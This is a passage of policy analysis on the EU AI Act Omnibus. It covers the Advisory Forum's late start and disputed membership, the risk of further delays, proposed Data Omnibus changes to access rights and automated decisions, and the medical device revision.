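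The AI Act Advisory Forum first met on 19 June, three days after Parliament's final vote on the Omnibus, according to FRA (2026). ECNL complains in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that the Forum started too late for both the Omnibus and the guidelines. This is true of the Omnibus, but the consultation on the draft high-risk guidelines stayed open for another month. The Commission did not list the Forum among its consultations in November 2025 because it had not yet created the Forum.

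If the Forum had started earlier, companies and campaigners would have had to answer each other there, rather than address legislators separately in open letters. This might not have changed the law, since the Forum's opinions aren't binding and many of the groups made their case in letters anyway.

The AI Advisory Forum's membership is also disputed. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page, it has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications, plus five permanent ones, including FRA and the three European standards bodies. ECNL counted 36 members from registered non-profits and concluded that only a fifth of the seats went to groups defending rights and the public interest. This measure is rough because trade associations can also be non-profits and academics may share the campaigners' concerns. Even so, it gives campaigners reason to worry about being outvoted.

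They gained some influence in November. At its second meeting, fourteen months after applications closed, the Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. One is Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, who had argued in March that the Act gave people too few remedies. The other is Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata, who represents commercial interests. For future work, the members first considered AI companions and AI agents, not the unfinished high-risk standards.

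### Will there be another delay?

Critics predicted another postponement, which has not happened so far, but it is still early. The last one began with a letter from chief executives thirteen months before the Annex III deadline, and the Commission proposed its bill eight and a half months before the deadline. The equivalent dates this time are early November 2026 and mid-March 2027. If most standards are still missing in March, industry will be able to repeat the argument that succeeded in 2026. Agreeing would be more embarrassing for the institutions this time, because they chose fixed dates to provide certainty.

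Critics had also warned that companies would treat the Omnibus as a precedent for reopening other protections. The Commission launched the Data Omnibus, the digital fitness check and the revision of medical device law in November and December 2025, before anyone had agreed to a delay. These initiatives are therefore part of the same programme as the Omnibus and don't show that it set a precedent.

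Supporters of the delay had relied on data protection law to protect people in the meantime, but in the Data Omnibus the Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Ines, the rejected accountant, can currently ask the supermarket for the score the hiring tool gave her. Under the proposal, the supermarket could argue that she only wants evidence for a discrimination claim. She would have a good answer, because checking how a company has used one's data is close to the purpose of the right. But she might have to win that argument before she saw her score, while her deadline for claiming compensation approached.

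The same bill would make fully automated decisions easier to justify. The GDPR allows them where they are necessary for a contract, and the Commission wanted to specify that an automated decision can be necessary even if a human could have made it. An employer with 5,000 applications for one post might then find it easier to defend rejecting most of them without human review. If legislators accept both changes before December 2027, applicants' data protection rights will be weakened before they gain any rights under the high-risk rules.

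The digital fitness check reviews how the EU's digital laws work together and what they cost companies in combination. It does not change any law, but the Commission could use its findings to justify another bill on the AI Act. A fair review could also document gaps in people's remedies, and CDT Europe would welcome that. To do this, the Commission would have to study the people whom AI systems assess as closely as it studies compliance costs, which it did not do for the Omnibus.

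Of the three, the medical device revision most directly threatens what the critics won. It would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, the outcome the Council prevented in the Omnibus talks. If it becomes law before August 2028, most of the AI Act's high-risk duties will never apply directly to the X-ray tool. One possible compromise is to copy the machinery deal, which sets a fixed date for writing AI requirements into sectoral law. But that would not satisfy the doctors, because it would leave out hospitals' duties.

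### The complaint that the law changed too little

Some critics objected that the Omnibus left the Act too demanding. In September, Raposo wrote that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time" and that the demands on high-risk systems were still excessive.

The final law supports much of this argument. The maker of a hiring tool will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. The Commission's savings estimates also suggest that little permanent relief survived. Apart from the temporary saving from delay, only the concessions for small mid-caps, worth about €2.5 million a year, remained largely intact.

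Some of the changes were more than cosmetic, contrary to Raposo's view. Machinery makers escaped most of the Act's direct requirements, and many more organisations are now allowed to use sensitive data to look for bias. Raposo and CDT Europe agree that the bill missed the Act's main flaw, but they disagree about whether that flaw is the burden on companies or the lack of remedies for people.

Reactions from business were mixed. Banks, whose credit-scoring systems are high-risk, welcomed the delay, although they still had to tell customers about chatbots from August (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Many of the 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies interviewed by Politico found the EU's whole deregulation programme too slow, costly and complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Martynas Barysas of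 BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, said efforts to cut burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks.

Those interviews covered around a dozen bills on subjects from chemicals to defence, so they provide little evidence about the AI Act. The complaint about slowness doesn't fit the AI Omnibus well, because the Omnibus became law eight months after the Commission proposed it.
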